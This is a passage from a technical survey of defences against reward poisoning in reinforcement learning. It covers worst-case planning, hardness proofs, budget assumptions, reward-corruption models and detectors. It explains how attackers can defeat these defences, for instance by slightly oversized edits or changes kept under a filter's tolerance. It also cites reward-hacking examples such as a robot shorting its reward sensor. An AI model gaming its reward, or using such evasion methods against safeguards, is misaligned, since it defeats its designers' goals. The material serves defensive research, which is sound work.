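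The theorem proves only that some tables are this bad. With one state and at most two binding actions, the defender still has a guarantee. In the seven-action example, where the Euclidean attack produced 7 for $a_1$, 8 for the target $a_4$ and 7 for $a_7$, a defender who suspected an $\ell_\infty$ attacker could play $a_1$ and $a_7$ each half the time and be sure of 7.

That helps the defender little, because an $\ell_\infty$ attacker has a lot of freedom to choose the table. Starting from the true rewards of 10, 3 and 9, the smallest possible largest change is 4, which brings $a_1$ down to 6 and $a_4$ up to 7. The attacker also has to bring $a_7$ down to 6 or below. Every other reward can move by up to 4 without increasing the largest change. If any of the remaining four actions has a true reward of at least 2, the attacker can set both it and $a_7$ to 6, and the three-way tie with $a_1$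 removes every guarantee.

### Any finite exponent: avoid the target's actions

With a finite exponent every change adds to the cost, and this is enough to restore a guarantee even if the defender does not know the exponent. Banihashem and colleagues first show that, as in the Euclidean case, the attacker never raises the reward of a non-target action. Suppose the attacker had raised it for some pair $(s,a)$. Putting that one entry back to its true value lowers the score of the deviation that takes $a$ in $s$. It does not affect the target policy or any other one-step deviation, because none of them ever takes $a$ in $s$. All the margins still hold, and the total change is smaller, so the original edit was not the cheapest. (With $\ell_\infty$ the last step fails, since restoring one entry may leave the largest change as it was.)

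The true reward of every non-target action is therefore at least its poisoned reward, so a policy that never takes the target policy's action has a true score at least as high as its poisoned score. The defender can find the best such policy by deleting the target policy's action from each state and planning with the remaining actions.

In the seven-action example, avoiding the target's action still guarantees 7, as in the Euclidean case, and no policy guarantees more if the exponent could be 1. The same strategy does much worse in the four-state chain. The target policy always goes right and there are only two actions, so avoiding the target's action means always going left, which keeps the learner in the worst state about 82% of the time. The guaranteed score is −2.02, far below the −0.42 the learner would have earned by following the target policy.

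The chain allows a better guarantee. The only binding pair is going left in $s_2$, and for any finite exponent the attacker raises a reward only where this deviation spends less time than the target policy. Those are the rewards for going right in $s_2$ and in $s_3$. The policy that is best under the true rewards takes neither action, so for every finite exponent its true score is at least its poisoned score of −0.03.

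### How the exponent changes the mixture

With several binding pairs the directions of the changes no longer settle the matter. Banihashem and colleagues derive the candidates for any known exponent strictly between 1 and infinity. As in the Euclidean case, the defender adds up the binding directions $d_{s,a}$ with non-negative multipliers. Each entry of the sum is then raised to the power $q=1/(p-1)$, keeping its sign, and the result is the difference between the true and the poisoned reward. For the table with 7, 8 and 7, the candidates are

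$$(7+\lambda_1^{\,q},\ \ 8-(\lambda_1+\lambda_7)^q,\ \ 7+\lambda_7^{\,q}).$$

When $p=2$, $q$ is 1 and everything is linear, so the defender can check the binding pairs one at a time. For other exponents the pairs interact. Take $p=1.5$, which gives $q=2$. If both multipliers are 1, the attacker cut each rival's reward by 1 but raised the target's by 4, because a smaller exponent penalises concentrated changes less and raising the target's reward helps against both rivals. The equal mixture of the three actions would then score two thirds of a point less than listed. The best worst-case policy plays the target 20% of the time. For any $p$ up to 2, that probability is $1/(1+2^q)$.

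If the attacker's exponent was above 2, a defender who wrongly assumed Euclidean distance loses nothing here, because $(\lambda_1+\lambda_7)^q\le\lambda_1^{\,q}+\lambda_7^{\,q}$ when $q\le1$ and the equal mixture's certificate still holds. So in one-state problems the dangerous mistake is to assume the attacker spread the change more evenly than it did.

### Why the best defence is hard to compute

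Banihashem and colleagues prove that, if the defender knows only that the exponent is finite, it is NP-hard to decide whether the optimal worst-case score reaches the target policy's poisoned score. No policy's worst-case score exceeds its poisoned score, and the target policy has the highest poisoned score, so the optimum can reach that level only if the target policy's worst-case score equals its poisoned score. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether the learner can follow the target policy without risk.

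The proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a reward table. A 3SAT problem has $n$ variables, each true or false, and $m$ clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. No known algorithm does this efficiently for all instances.

The environment in the proof has $4n+m+4$ states and $2n+2$ actions. All $2n+1$ rival actions in the starting state are binding. Their multipliers are a reference $u_0$ and a pair $u_i,v_i$ for each variable, where a large $u_i$ stands for "true" and a large $v_i$ for "false". For very large exponents, the attacker's changes are all nearly the same size, so only their signs matter. Banihashem and colleagues choose the transitions so that the sign of the change in each state depends on a particular combination of the multipliers. A negative combination means the attacker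 raised the target's reward there. The weight in the table below is proportional to the time the target policy spends in the state.

| States | Combination | Weight of each | When it is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Sum of all multipliers | $6n^2+m-\tfrac12$ | Never |
| Two per variable | $0.9u_0-(u_i+v_i)$ and $(u_i+v_i)-1.1u_0$ | $3n$ | Both, if $u_i+v_i$ is close to $u_0$ |
| Two per variable | $0.9u_0-(u_i-v_i)$ and $0.9u_0-(v_i-u_i)$ | 1 | One of them, if $u_i$ and $v_i$ differ by more than $0.9u_0$ |
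| One per clause | $0.95u_0$ minus the three multipliers that match the clause | 1 | If the assignment satisfies the clause |

If an assignment satisfies every clause, setting the multipliers to match it makes the first state contribute $6n^2+m-\tfrac12$. The states in the second row contribute $-6n^2$, those in the third row cancel, and the clauses contribute $-m$. The total is $-\tfrac12$, so under this candidate the target policy's true score is below its poisoned score. Scaling up the candidate makes the shortfall arbitrarily large. If no assignment satisfies every clause, the total is positive for every choice of multipliers, because at least one negative contribution is missing. The three remaining states take up too little time to change the sign. The rest of the proof extends this to smaller exponents. A fast way to decide whether the target policy is safe would therefore solve 3SAT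 quickly.

A similar reduction proves hardness for a defender who knows that the attacker's cost is $\ell_\infty$. This hardness is worst-case, and the environments in the proof are contrived. It does not rule out a fast solution for the chain, where the signs of a single direction were enough. The fallback of avoiding the target policy's actions is still as easy to compute as before.

### The sum of absolute changes

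If the defender knows that the exponent is 1, the problem becomes easy again. Each unit of change then adds the same amount to the attacker's objective wherever the attacker makes it, so the attacker changes only the rewards where a unit has the most effect. The defender needs to know which rewards the attacker might have raised, but not by how much, because the increase could be any amount.

For each of the target policy's own state-action pairs, the defender checks whether some non-negative multipliers make the combination

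$$D=\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\lambda(s,a)\,d_{s,a}$$

equal to exactly $-1$ at that pair, with no entry of $D$ above 1 in absolute value. An entry of $-1$ means that raising this reward by one unit saves the attacker exactly as much as it costs. The attacker might then have raised it by any amount, and its true value could be arbitrarily low. Each check is a small linear program. Non-target pairs never need one, because their entries in $D$ cannot be negative. The defender then forbids the pairs that pass the test and finds the best policy for the poisoned rewards among the remaining actions. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this policy has the best worst case.

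When the true rewards are 10 for $a_1$, 3 for $a_4$ and 9 for $a_7$, the smallest attack by absolute sum changes the rewards by a total of 8. The attacker can raise $a_4$ to 11 and leave the others alone, or cut $a_1$ by up to 1 and raise $a_4$ by correspondingly less. Cutting $a_1$ by more than 1 would mean cutting $a_7$ too, which increases the total. The poisoned rewards for $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ can therefore lie anywhere on the line from $(9,10,9)$ to $(10,11,9)$. In every case the test singles out the target action, and the defence plays the best of the others.

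The next table compares this defence with the Euclidean one under both kinds of attack. Each entry gives the certified score, then the true score.

| Attacker minimised | Poisoned $a_1,a_4,a_7$ | Defence that assumes Euclidean distance | Defence that assumes the absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 7, 8, 7 | 7.33, then 7.33 | 7, then 9 to 10 |
| Absolute sum | 9, 10, 9 | 9.33, then 7.33 | 9, then 9 to 10 |
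| Absolute sum | 10, 11, 9 | 10.5, then 6.5 | 10, then 10 |

The ranges arise because $a_1$ and $a_7$ are equally good choices for the defence when their listed rewards tie. In the last two rows, the Euclidean defence still improves on the undefended learner's 3, but its certificate is false.

The chain shows this more clearly. The attack with the smallest sum of absolute changes alters only one reward, raising the one for going right in $s_3$ from −0.5 to about 0.68. A defender who assumes Euclidean distance adopts the same policy as before, which has a certified score of 0.43 but an actual score of 0.03. A defender who assumes the absolute sum forbids going right in $s_3$. All the other rewards are genuine, so planning with them gives the best policy under the true rewards, with a certified and actual score of 0.34.

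### Noise before and after the attack

Even if the defender assumes the right cost, the attacker may not solve the assumed problem exactly. Banihashem and colleagues tested this in the navigation environment and the grid world, with an attacker whose cost was Euclidean distance, a margin of 0.1 and a defender who set no upper limit on the margin. They added independent Gaussian noise to every reward, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.5, and averaged 100 runs at each level. They added the noise before the attack in one experiment, as if the attacker had misjudged the true rewards, and after the attack in the other, so that the defender received a noisy copy of the poisoned rewards.

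The defence scored better than the undefended learner in both experiments, but noise after the attack did more harm. Noise before the attack leaves the structure of the table intact. The attacker solves the usual problem for slightly wrong rewards $R+N$, the binding pairs still tie exactly, and the defence has its full guarantee under $R+N$. Under the true reward,

$$\rho^{\pi_D}\ \ge\ \hat\rho^{\pi_D}-\langle\psi^{\pi_D},N\rangle .$$

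The last term is an average of the errors, weighted by how often the policy encounters each one, so it never exceeds the largest error and is usually much smaller.

Noise after the attack breaks the ties, so a defender using a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ usually finds one binding pair where the attack produced several. Suppose noise changes the rewards from 7, 8 and 7 to 7.04, 8 and 6.96. Only $a_1$ now looks binding, so the defence splits its choices between $a_1$ and the target. It certifies 7.52 but earns 6.5, compared with 7.33 from the full mixture. Stronger noise can also lift another policy above the target, so the defender assumes the wrong target.

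To check that missing pairs were the cause, the experimenters reran the defence with a tolerance of $10^{-1}$, at which the example's gaps of 0.96 and 1.04 count as a tie. This made the defence more robust to the noise but lowered its score when there was no noise. A tolerance of 0.1 equals the margin used in the experiments, so the defender treats every deviation that trails by up to 0.2 as one that the attacker might have pushed down. Each deviation wrongly included adds a needless constraint to the linear program. Banihashem and colleagues leave a systematic way to choose the tolerance to future work.

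Random noise is also a mild test because it isn't chosen to defeat the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can make an edit slightly larger than the minimum and choose which ties to break. In the seven-action example, suppose $a_2$ has a true reward of 5. The attacker makes the usual Euclidean edit and also raises $a_2$ to 7.01, which increases the size of the edit from 6.16 to 6.48. Now $a_2$ is the closest rival and, at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the only binding action. The defence plays $a_2$ and the target equally, certifies 7.5 but earns 4. Avoiding the target action does not restore the guarantee either, because $a_2$ has the highest remaining listed reward but a true reward of only 5. A tolerance of 0.1 stops this attack, but the attacker can raise $a_2$ to 7.2 instead, which increases the size of the edit to 6.55 and still leaves the target 0.8 ahead of $a_2$.

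## Assuming a fixed budget instead of a cheapest attack

An attacker who raises $a_2$ to 7.01 defeats the defence by changing the rewards slightly more than necessary. A defender can guard against this by assuming that the attacker changed the rewards by at most some budget $B$, rather than by as little as possible. Banihashem and colleagues describe such a budget as the usual assumption in earlier work on robust learners. The cheapest-attack assumption narrows down the direction from $\hat R$ to the true reward, whereas a budget limits only the distance.

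### The worst reward table within the budget

The candidates are now all tables $R$ with $\lVert R-\hat R\rVert_p\le B$, a ball around the poisoned reward. A policy's true score is its poisoned score plus the dot product of its occupancy measure $\psi^\pi$ with the difference $R-\hat R$. The lowest value that this product can take is $-B$ times the dual norm of $\psi^\pi$, so

$$\min_{\lVert R-\hat R\rVert_p\le B}\rho^\pi=\hat\rho^\pi-B\,\lVert\psi^\pi\rVert_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

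The dual norm measures how much one unit of change can hurt the policy if it falls in the worst place.

| Budget limits | Worst case for the policy | Loss in score |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes ($\ell_1$) | The whole cut falls on the pair the policy uses most | $B$ times the largest entry of $\psi^\pi$ |
| Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) | Each reward falls in proportion to its entry in $\psi^\pi$ | $B$ times $\sqrt{\sum\psi^\pi(s,a)^2}$ |
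| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | Every reward falls by $B$ | $B$ |

The entries of every occupancy measure add up to one, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $B$ makes every policy's worst-case score exactly $B$ lower than its poisoned score. The target policy has the highest poisoned score, so it also has the highest worst-case score for any $B$. A defender who assumes only that no reward changed by more than $B$, and maximizes the worst-case score, will therefore choose the target policy.

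Under the other two budgets, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, a policy can reduce its loss by spreading its time over many state-action pairs. In the 18-state grid world, a deterministic policy uses only 18 of the 72 pairs, so its loss under an $\ell_2$ budget is at least $B/\sqrt{18}$, or $0.24B$. A policy that spread its time evenly over all 72 pairs would lose only $0.12B$, although the transitions may not allow such a policy. Finding the best policy is a linear program for an $\ell_1$ budget and a convex problem for an $\ell_2$ budget, and both can be solved efficiently.

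### Three actions listed at 7, 8 and 7

In the seven-action example, suppose the four unaltered actions each have a reward below 3, so the defender can ignore them. Always playing the target has a worst case of $8-B$ under all three budgets. Playing $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ equally has a worst case of $22/3-B/3$ under an $\ell_1$ budget, which is better than the target's when $B$ exceeds 1. No other mixture beats the better of these two, so the best policy under that budget switches from the target to the equal mixture at $B=1$.

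Under an $\ell_2$ budget the change is gradual. The equal mixture does better than the target once $B$ exceeds about 1.58, but the best policy starts to mix as soon as $B$ exceeds 1. The best policy can be found by lowering every listed reward above some level $\lambda$ to $\lambda$, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the changes use exactly the budget. No policy can earn more than $\lambda$ with these lowered rewards, and the best policy guarantees $\lambda$ by playing each action in proportion to how far its listed reward exceeds $\lambda$. With $B=3$, the level is $17/3$ and the excesses are $4/3$, $7/3$ and $4/3$, so the policy plays the target 47% of the time and the others 27% each.

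The actual attack had an $\ell_1$ size of 10, an $\ell_2$ size of $\sqrt{38}\approx6.16$ and an $\ell_\infty$ size of 5. The next table shows what a defender would do if it knew the size exactly.

| Budget | Target's worst case | Equal mixture's worst case | Best policy for $a_1,a_4,a_7$ | Its guarantee | Its true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, 10 | −2 | 4 | One third each | 4 | 7.33 |
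| $\ell_2$, 6.16 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 30%, 40%, 30% | 3.81 | 6.92 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 5 | 3 | 2.33 | Always $a_4$ | 3 | 3 |

The guarantees are much lower than the $22/3$ that the cheapest-attack assumption gives for the same equal mixture. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the defence also still plays the target more often than either alternative. With one state, assuming only a norm budget never gives the defender a reason to play the action that looks best less often than another. If a policy played $a_1$ more often than $a_4$, swapping the two probabilities would leave the loss unchanged and raise the poisoned score.

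A large budget can also lead the defender to play actions whose rewards the attacker never changed. If $a_2$ has a reward of 5, the best policy for an $\ell_1$ budget plays it once $B$ exceeds 7. With $B=10$, that policy plays all four actions equally and earns 6.75. A defender who assumes a cheapest attack knows that the true reward of $a_2$ is 5 and does not play it.

In return, the budget defence does not depend on the attacker's motives. When the attack raises $a_2$ from 5 to 7.01, the cheapest-attack defence certifies 7.5 but earns 4. A defender with an $\ell_2$ budget of 6.48, the exact size of this attack, plays the target 31% of the time and each of the other three actions 23%. This defender certifies 4.0 and earns 6.5. Underestimating the budget also does less harm than underestimating the margin, which removes all protection at once. In the original attack, a defender who assumes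 $B=3$, about half the true size, still earns 6.47.

With several states, the policy can also reduce its loss by moving around. The attack on the four-state chain had sizes of 1.60, 0.90 and 0.69 in the three norms, and gives the following worst cases:

| Policy | Poisoned score | $\ell_1$ budget, 1.60 | $\ell_2$ budget, 0.90 | $\ell_\infty$ budget, 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: always right | 0.11 | −1.17 | −0.61 | −0.58 |
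| Truly best policy | −0.03 | −0.78 | −0.62 | −0.72 |
| Worst-case defence for a cheapest attack | 0.03 | −0.52 | −0.46 | −0.66 |

The target policy does badly under an $\ell_1$ budget because it spends 79% of its time on one state-action pair. But under an $\ell_2$ budget of exactly the right size, its worst case is slightly better than that of the policy that is optimal under the true rewards.

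### Using both assumptions at once

A defender who believes that the attacker was both economical and limited can keep only the candidates that satisfy both conditions, by intersecting the consistent set with an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $B$. Let $K$ be the set of vectors whose dot product with every binding direction $d_{s,a}$ is at least zero. The lowest true score over the combined set is

$$\hat\rho^\pi-B\cdot\mathrm{dist}(\psi^\pi,K),$$

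where $\mathrm{dist}$ is the Euclidean distance from the policy's occupancy measure to the nearest point of $K$. A policy that passes the alignment test of the original defence has its occupancy measure inside $K$ and loses nothing. Any other policy loses a finite amount, where the consistent set alone gave minus infinity. The budget alone would subtract $B$ times the distance from $\psi^\pi$ to zero. Since zero is in $K$, the combined guarantee is never worse than the guarantee from an $\ell_2$ budget alone.

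For the target action in the example, the occupancy measure is $(0,1,0)$ and the nearest point of $K$ is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, at a distance of $\sqrt6/3\approx0.82$. The target's worst case is therefore $8-0.82B$, while the equal mixture guarantees $22/3$ for every $B$. The two are equal at $B=\sqrt6/3$, where the best policy switches directly from the target to the equal mixture. At this budget, the attacker could have started from a table where all three actions had reward $22/3$, so that the target had no advantage.

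The defender therefore doesn't need a precise budget. In the three-action example, any budget above 0.82 leads to the equal mixture, and the attack's actual size was $\sqrt{38}$, more than seven times that. With the correct budget of $\sqrt{38}$, the target's worst case is 2.97, close to its true score of 3. In the chain, the threshold is 0.14 and the attack's actual size was 0.90.

The intersection also removes reward tables that differ without affecting any decision. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa et al., 2026) shows that an uncertainty ball contains whole families of such tables. It uses potential-based shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. Cutting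 every reward by $B$, the worst case under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, is one such change.

Liu and colleagues keep one representative of each family, and report higher returns and faster training than earlier robust methods. This step is unnecessary if the attacker makes the smallest Euclidean change that works. Such an attacker never uses shaping, because each binding direction is the difference between two occupancy measures and shaping adds the same amount to both scores. In the three-action example, the entire gain comes from knowing this. A defender who knew only the $\ell_2$ budget and that the three true rewards add up to 22 would choose the same policies as one who used the combined set.

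Combining the assumptions does not make the defence safer if the attacker changed the rewards more than necessary. Intersecting the two sets of candidates can only remove candidates, so a false certificate stays false. When the attacker raises $a_2$ to 7.01, the combined defence with a budget of 6.48 plays the same policy as the original defence and gives the same false certificate.

### Planning when the rewards are uncertain

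Researchers studied planning against a set of possible rewards long before anyone applied it to poisoning. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must reach a goal while an opponent places hidden sensors. Each sensor placement gives a different table of costs, and the robot must choose its policy without knowing which one applies. The paper treats this as a zero-sum game and solves it with a linear program over visit frequencies. The robot's best strategy is usually to choose its route at random. In the paper's laser-tag map, the opponent can place one sensor in any of four locations, facing any of eight directions, and its best strategy puts nearly all its probability on four of the 32 placements.

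An $\ell_1$ budget on poisoned rewards gives a problem of the same form. The worst-case attack spends the whole budget on a single state-action pair, so the defender only has to consider $|S||A|$ tables, one for each pair. McMahan, Gordon and Blum also give a faster method than solving the full linear program. It plans against the opponent's current mixture of cost tables, adds the resulting policy to a list, finds the opponent's best mixture against the list, and repeats until planning produces no new policy. On their path-planning problems, this was at least ten times as fast.

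Regan and Boutilier's work on minimax regret belongs to the same literature, as does the broader theory of robust Markov decision processes, which mostly deals with uncertain transitions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains that uncertain rewards are easier to handle because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. An efficient solution normally requires the uncertainty to be independent between states when the transitions are uncertain, but not when the rewards are. This matters for poisoning because a budget shared across the whole table links the states. However, the best policy can then depend on where the learner starts, whereas in an ordinary decision process a single policy is best from every state.

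McMahan, Gordon and Blum assume that the robot never observes the costs while it is acting. They write that the problem becomes much harder without this assumption, because the robot might want to test a route before using it. In a small example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but the learner does not know which. It can guarantee only a score of $\tfrac12$ if it cannot see its rewards, but if it can, one trial shows which action is better, and the guarantee rises to 0.995 with $\gamma=0.99$.

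For a norm ball, however, observing the true rewards while acting would not raise the best guarantee. Grand-Clément proves this for every set of rewards that is closed, bounded and convex (it contains every average of its members). In the two-action example, adding the averages would include the table where both actions have reward $\tfrac12$, so a trial would give no useful information in that case. The combined set of the previous section is also closed, bounded and convex. In the three-action example, its worst table gives every action a reward of $22/3$. Observation can still help a learner whose true rewards are not the worst ones, but the defender cannot count on that in advance.

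### Worst-case planning as a penalty on the policy

Subtracting $B\lVert\psi^\pi\rVert$ from the score looks like regularisation, which adds a term to the learning objective to discourage extreme solutions. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) shows more generally that a regularised policy is the best response to a worst-case reward.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) proves an exact version for a budget that applies separately in each state. If the true rewards in state $s$ can differ from the listed rewards by at most $\alpha_s$ in Euclidean norm, the worst case subtracts $\alpha_s\lVert\pi(\cdot|s)\rVert_2$ each time the learner visits $s$. The learner can then add this penalty to ordinary planning methods, and policy iteration converges at the same rate as in an ordinary decision process. In a 5-by-5 maze where the transitions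 were also uncertain, evaluating one policy took 0.02 seconds with penalties and 54.8 seconds with direct worst-case optimisation.

A budget of radius $\alpha$ in each state allows more change than a single budget of radius $\alpha$ for the whole table. With 18 states, the total change can be as large as $4.2\alpha$. Every deterministic policy loses exactly $\alpha$ under the per-state budget, because its action probabilities in each state have a norm of 1. The learner can therefore reduce the loss only by randomising its actions, not by spreading its visits across states. If the attacker has one overall budget, the correct penalty is the one on the occupancy measure.

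Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which is more widely used, rewards randomness directly by adding the entropy of the learner's action probabilities to the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that this objective equals the lowest return over a certain set of reward functions. The set depends on the policy, so the objective evaluates different policies against different rewards.

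The size of this set matters because the one Derman and colleagues derive for the plain entropy bonus contains only rewards that are higher than the listed ones, by at least $\ln(1/\pi(a|s))$. A guarantee over that set does not cover an attacker who made the target policy look better than it is. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires at least one reward to be no higher than listed, so that the adversary can do some harm. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a slack $\epsilon$ that enlarges the set and adds the constant $\epsilon$ to the penalty.

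With one state and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the candidates with slack $\epsilon$ are the tables for which

$$\sum_a e^{\hat R(a)-R(a)}\le e^{\epsilon}.$$

For the listed rewards 7, 8 and 7, the best policy plays the target 58% of the time and the others 21% each. The true rewards of 10, 3 and 9 fall within the set only if $\epsilon$ is slightly above 5, which gives a guarantee of 3.55, while the policy's true score is 5.76. An entropy bonus partly protects the learner against this attack, but less well than a suitable norm budget. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers the guarantee without changing the policy, since it subtracts the same constant from every policy's worst case. To hedge more, the learner has to increase the weight of the entropy bonus.

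### When nobody attacked the rewards

Rewards can also be wrong by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies learners whose observed rewards differ from the true ones because of sensor faults, software bugs or poorly specified goals. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a boat-racing game, a learner collected points by circling in a lagoon and lost every race.

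They reject the assumption that the true reward is always within some small $\epsilon$ of the observed one, since a corrupted state can look excellent and be worth nothing. Instead they assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt, however badly. This is a budget on the number of changes. In the three-action example, suppose that no true reward can be negative and that at most one of the three observed rewards is wrong. In the worst case, the wrong reward is the one that contributes most to the policy's score, and its true value is zero. The best policy makes the three contributions equal, so it plays the target 30% of the time and the others 35% each, which guarantees a score of 4.87. Unlike with a norm budget, the defender plays the best-looking action least, because its reward would fall furthest if its true value were zero. If all three rewards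 could be wrong, as they were in the actual attack, these actions would guarantee nothing.

A defender has to assume something about the errors. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with one in which every reward $r$ between 0 and 1 becomes $1-r$. The corruption makes the two look identical, so a policy behaves the same way in both, and if it does well in one it does badly in the other.

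Limiting the number of corrupt states is not always enough. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states where a Bayesian learner, which weighs the possible true rewards by their probability, still has an average regret of $1-1/n$ with $n$ risky states. The learner settles on one state, which is the worst state in another environment that produces the same observations. They suggest that the learner instead choose at random among states that look good, which helps when the good states greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

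"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proposes letting the learner observe the reward of a state from other states, for example through stories or a supervisor's evaluations. If at most $q$ states give false reports, the learner can trust any report from a safe state, or the majority of reports from more than $2q$ states. This works well for a faulty sensor, which distorts reports only in the state where the fault occurs. An attacker who edits the reward table before anyone reads it would corrupt every report in the same way, and the majority would be wrong.

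In inverse reward design, the reward is wrong because an honest designer made a mistake. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designed reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the designer is likely to choose a reward if optimising it in the training environment produces behaviour with high true value. The learner infers a probability distribution over the true rewards and plans cautiously in new environments, because the designed reward may not have been chosen to distinguish good behaviour from bad there.

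Inverse reward design resembles the defence against a cheapest attack, since both infer the true reward from a model of whoever wrote the observed one. But the same table leads to opposite conclusions under the two methods. A designer who lists 7, 8 and 7 presumably wants the learner to play $a_4$, and would be unlikely to write that table if the true rewards were 10, 3 and 9, because it leads to an action worth 3. A learner using inverse reward design would therefore treat the table as good evidence for playing $a_4$ in this environment, and would be cautious only in a different one. If an attacker wrote the table, the learner would be treating the attacker's target as evidence of what its designer wanted.

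## Detecting and repairing altered rewards

A defender who plans against an attacker's budget treats every reward as suspect. If it could tell which rewards the attacker changed, it could repair those and rely on the rest. Detection means deciding whether an attacker changed any rewards, or which ones. Repair means deleting the altered rewards or replacing them with better estimates. Repair is harder, since a defender can know that a reward is false without knowing the true one.

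Detecting and repairing an altered reward both require information beyond the reward's observed value: a model of normal rewards, repeated samples of the same reward, or a source that the attacker cannot reach.

Repeated samples help if the attacker altered only some of them. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 3, and the defender has 100 records of it, but the attacker raised the reward to 20 in 30 of them. The mean of the records is 8.1, but the median is still 3. If the attacker had changed all 100 records to 8, they would all agree, and the defender would have no unaltered records to compare them with.

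In the four-state chain, a model of normal rewards can help the defender recover the true ones. Suppose the defender knows that the true reward depends only on the state. The poisoned table lists −0.50 for going left in $s_3$ and 0.19 for going right, so at least one of the two is false. Without further assumptions, the defender cannot tell which. If the attacker made the smallest Euclidean change, the reward for going left in $s_3$ is unaltered, because that state-action pair is neither binding nor chosen by the target policy. The true reward for going right must then also be −0.50. This gives $\alpha = 1.23$, which determines every other true reward in the chain.

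### Filtering out unusual rewards

The simplest detector discards rewards that lie far from the others. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) tested one in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, using a simulated radio network. A deep reinforcement learning controller sets the antennas and a reflecting panel, and its reward is the data rate. The attacker waits until the controller is doing well, then either flips the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1.

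The defence collects ten rewards at the start of training, which it assumes are clean, and computes their mean and standard deviation. It clips each later reward to between −2 and 2 and discards it if it is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Accepted rewards update both statistics. The defended controller reached a higher data rate than the undefended one under the sign-flipping attack, averaged over ten random seeds. A stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked well. Tashman and Cherkaoui do not report how many altered rewards the filter caught or how many genuine ones it discarded.

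Sign flips are easy to catch. If normal rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a flipped reward of −1 is almost seven standard deviations from the mean. A halved reward of 0.5 is only 1.7 away, so the filter accepts it. In one of their settings, Tashman and Cherkaoui found that scaling rewards hurt the undefended controller more than flipping them did, but they show the defence only against flipping. They expect it to handle other manipulations because it does not depend on the form of the attack. However, an attacker who knows the limit can stay within it and, because accepted rewards update the mean, gradually shift the mean. A stricter limit leaves less room for this but discards more genuine rewards, about 32% of them if rewards are normally distributed and the limit is one standard deviation.

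Attacks on deep reinforcement learning don't need to change rewards by much or often. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Xu, Zeng and Singh made learners adopt poor policies by corrupting the rewards on a small fraction of training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. Xu and Singh's later targeted attack, in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), limits both the total change and the largest change on any single step. If the single-step limit is smaller than a filter's tolerance, the filter will catch few of the altered rewards.

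A filter for extreme values is even less use against the cheapest Euclidean attack, which tends to make the table look more ordinary. The true reward is $\hat R+\sum\alpha_{s,a}d_{s,a}$, and every binding direction has a dot product of $-\epsilon_\dagger$ with $\hat R$. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert R\rVert_2^2-\lVert\hat R\rVert_2^2=\lVert R-\hat R\rVert_2^2-2\epsilon_\dagger\sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta}\alpha_{s,a}.$$

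The attack leaves the sum of the rewards unchanged, so whenever the right side is positive, the poisoned rewards have a smaller variance than the true ones. In the seven-action example, the right side is $38-10=28$, and the standard deviation of the three altered rewards falls from 3.1 to 0.5. The attacker lowered the two best rewards and raised the poor one. The variance also falls in the chain.

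### Comparing several environments

*Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi, 2023) trains a learner in several environments with different transition probabilities. The learner picks the action with the highest average Q-value across them. To detect poisoning, it divides the variance of the observed rewards across the environments by the variance that unpoisoned rewards should have, and it flags an attack if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

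The test assumes the attacker cannot poison every environment. Suppose an action's clean rewards in three environments are 2, 3 and 4, which have a variance of 1. Raising the 4 to 9 increases the variance to 14.3, which most thresholds would catch. Raising all three rewards by 5 leaves the variance at 1, and lowering only the 4 to 3 reduces it to a third. The test also needs the expected clean reward in each environment, and a defender who has those numbers could catch all three changes by comparing them directly with the observed rewards. Bouhaddi and Adi's introduction mentions experimental results, but the paper describes no experiments.

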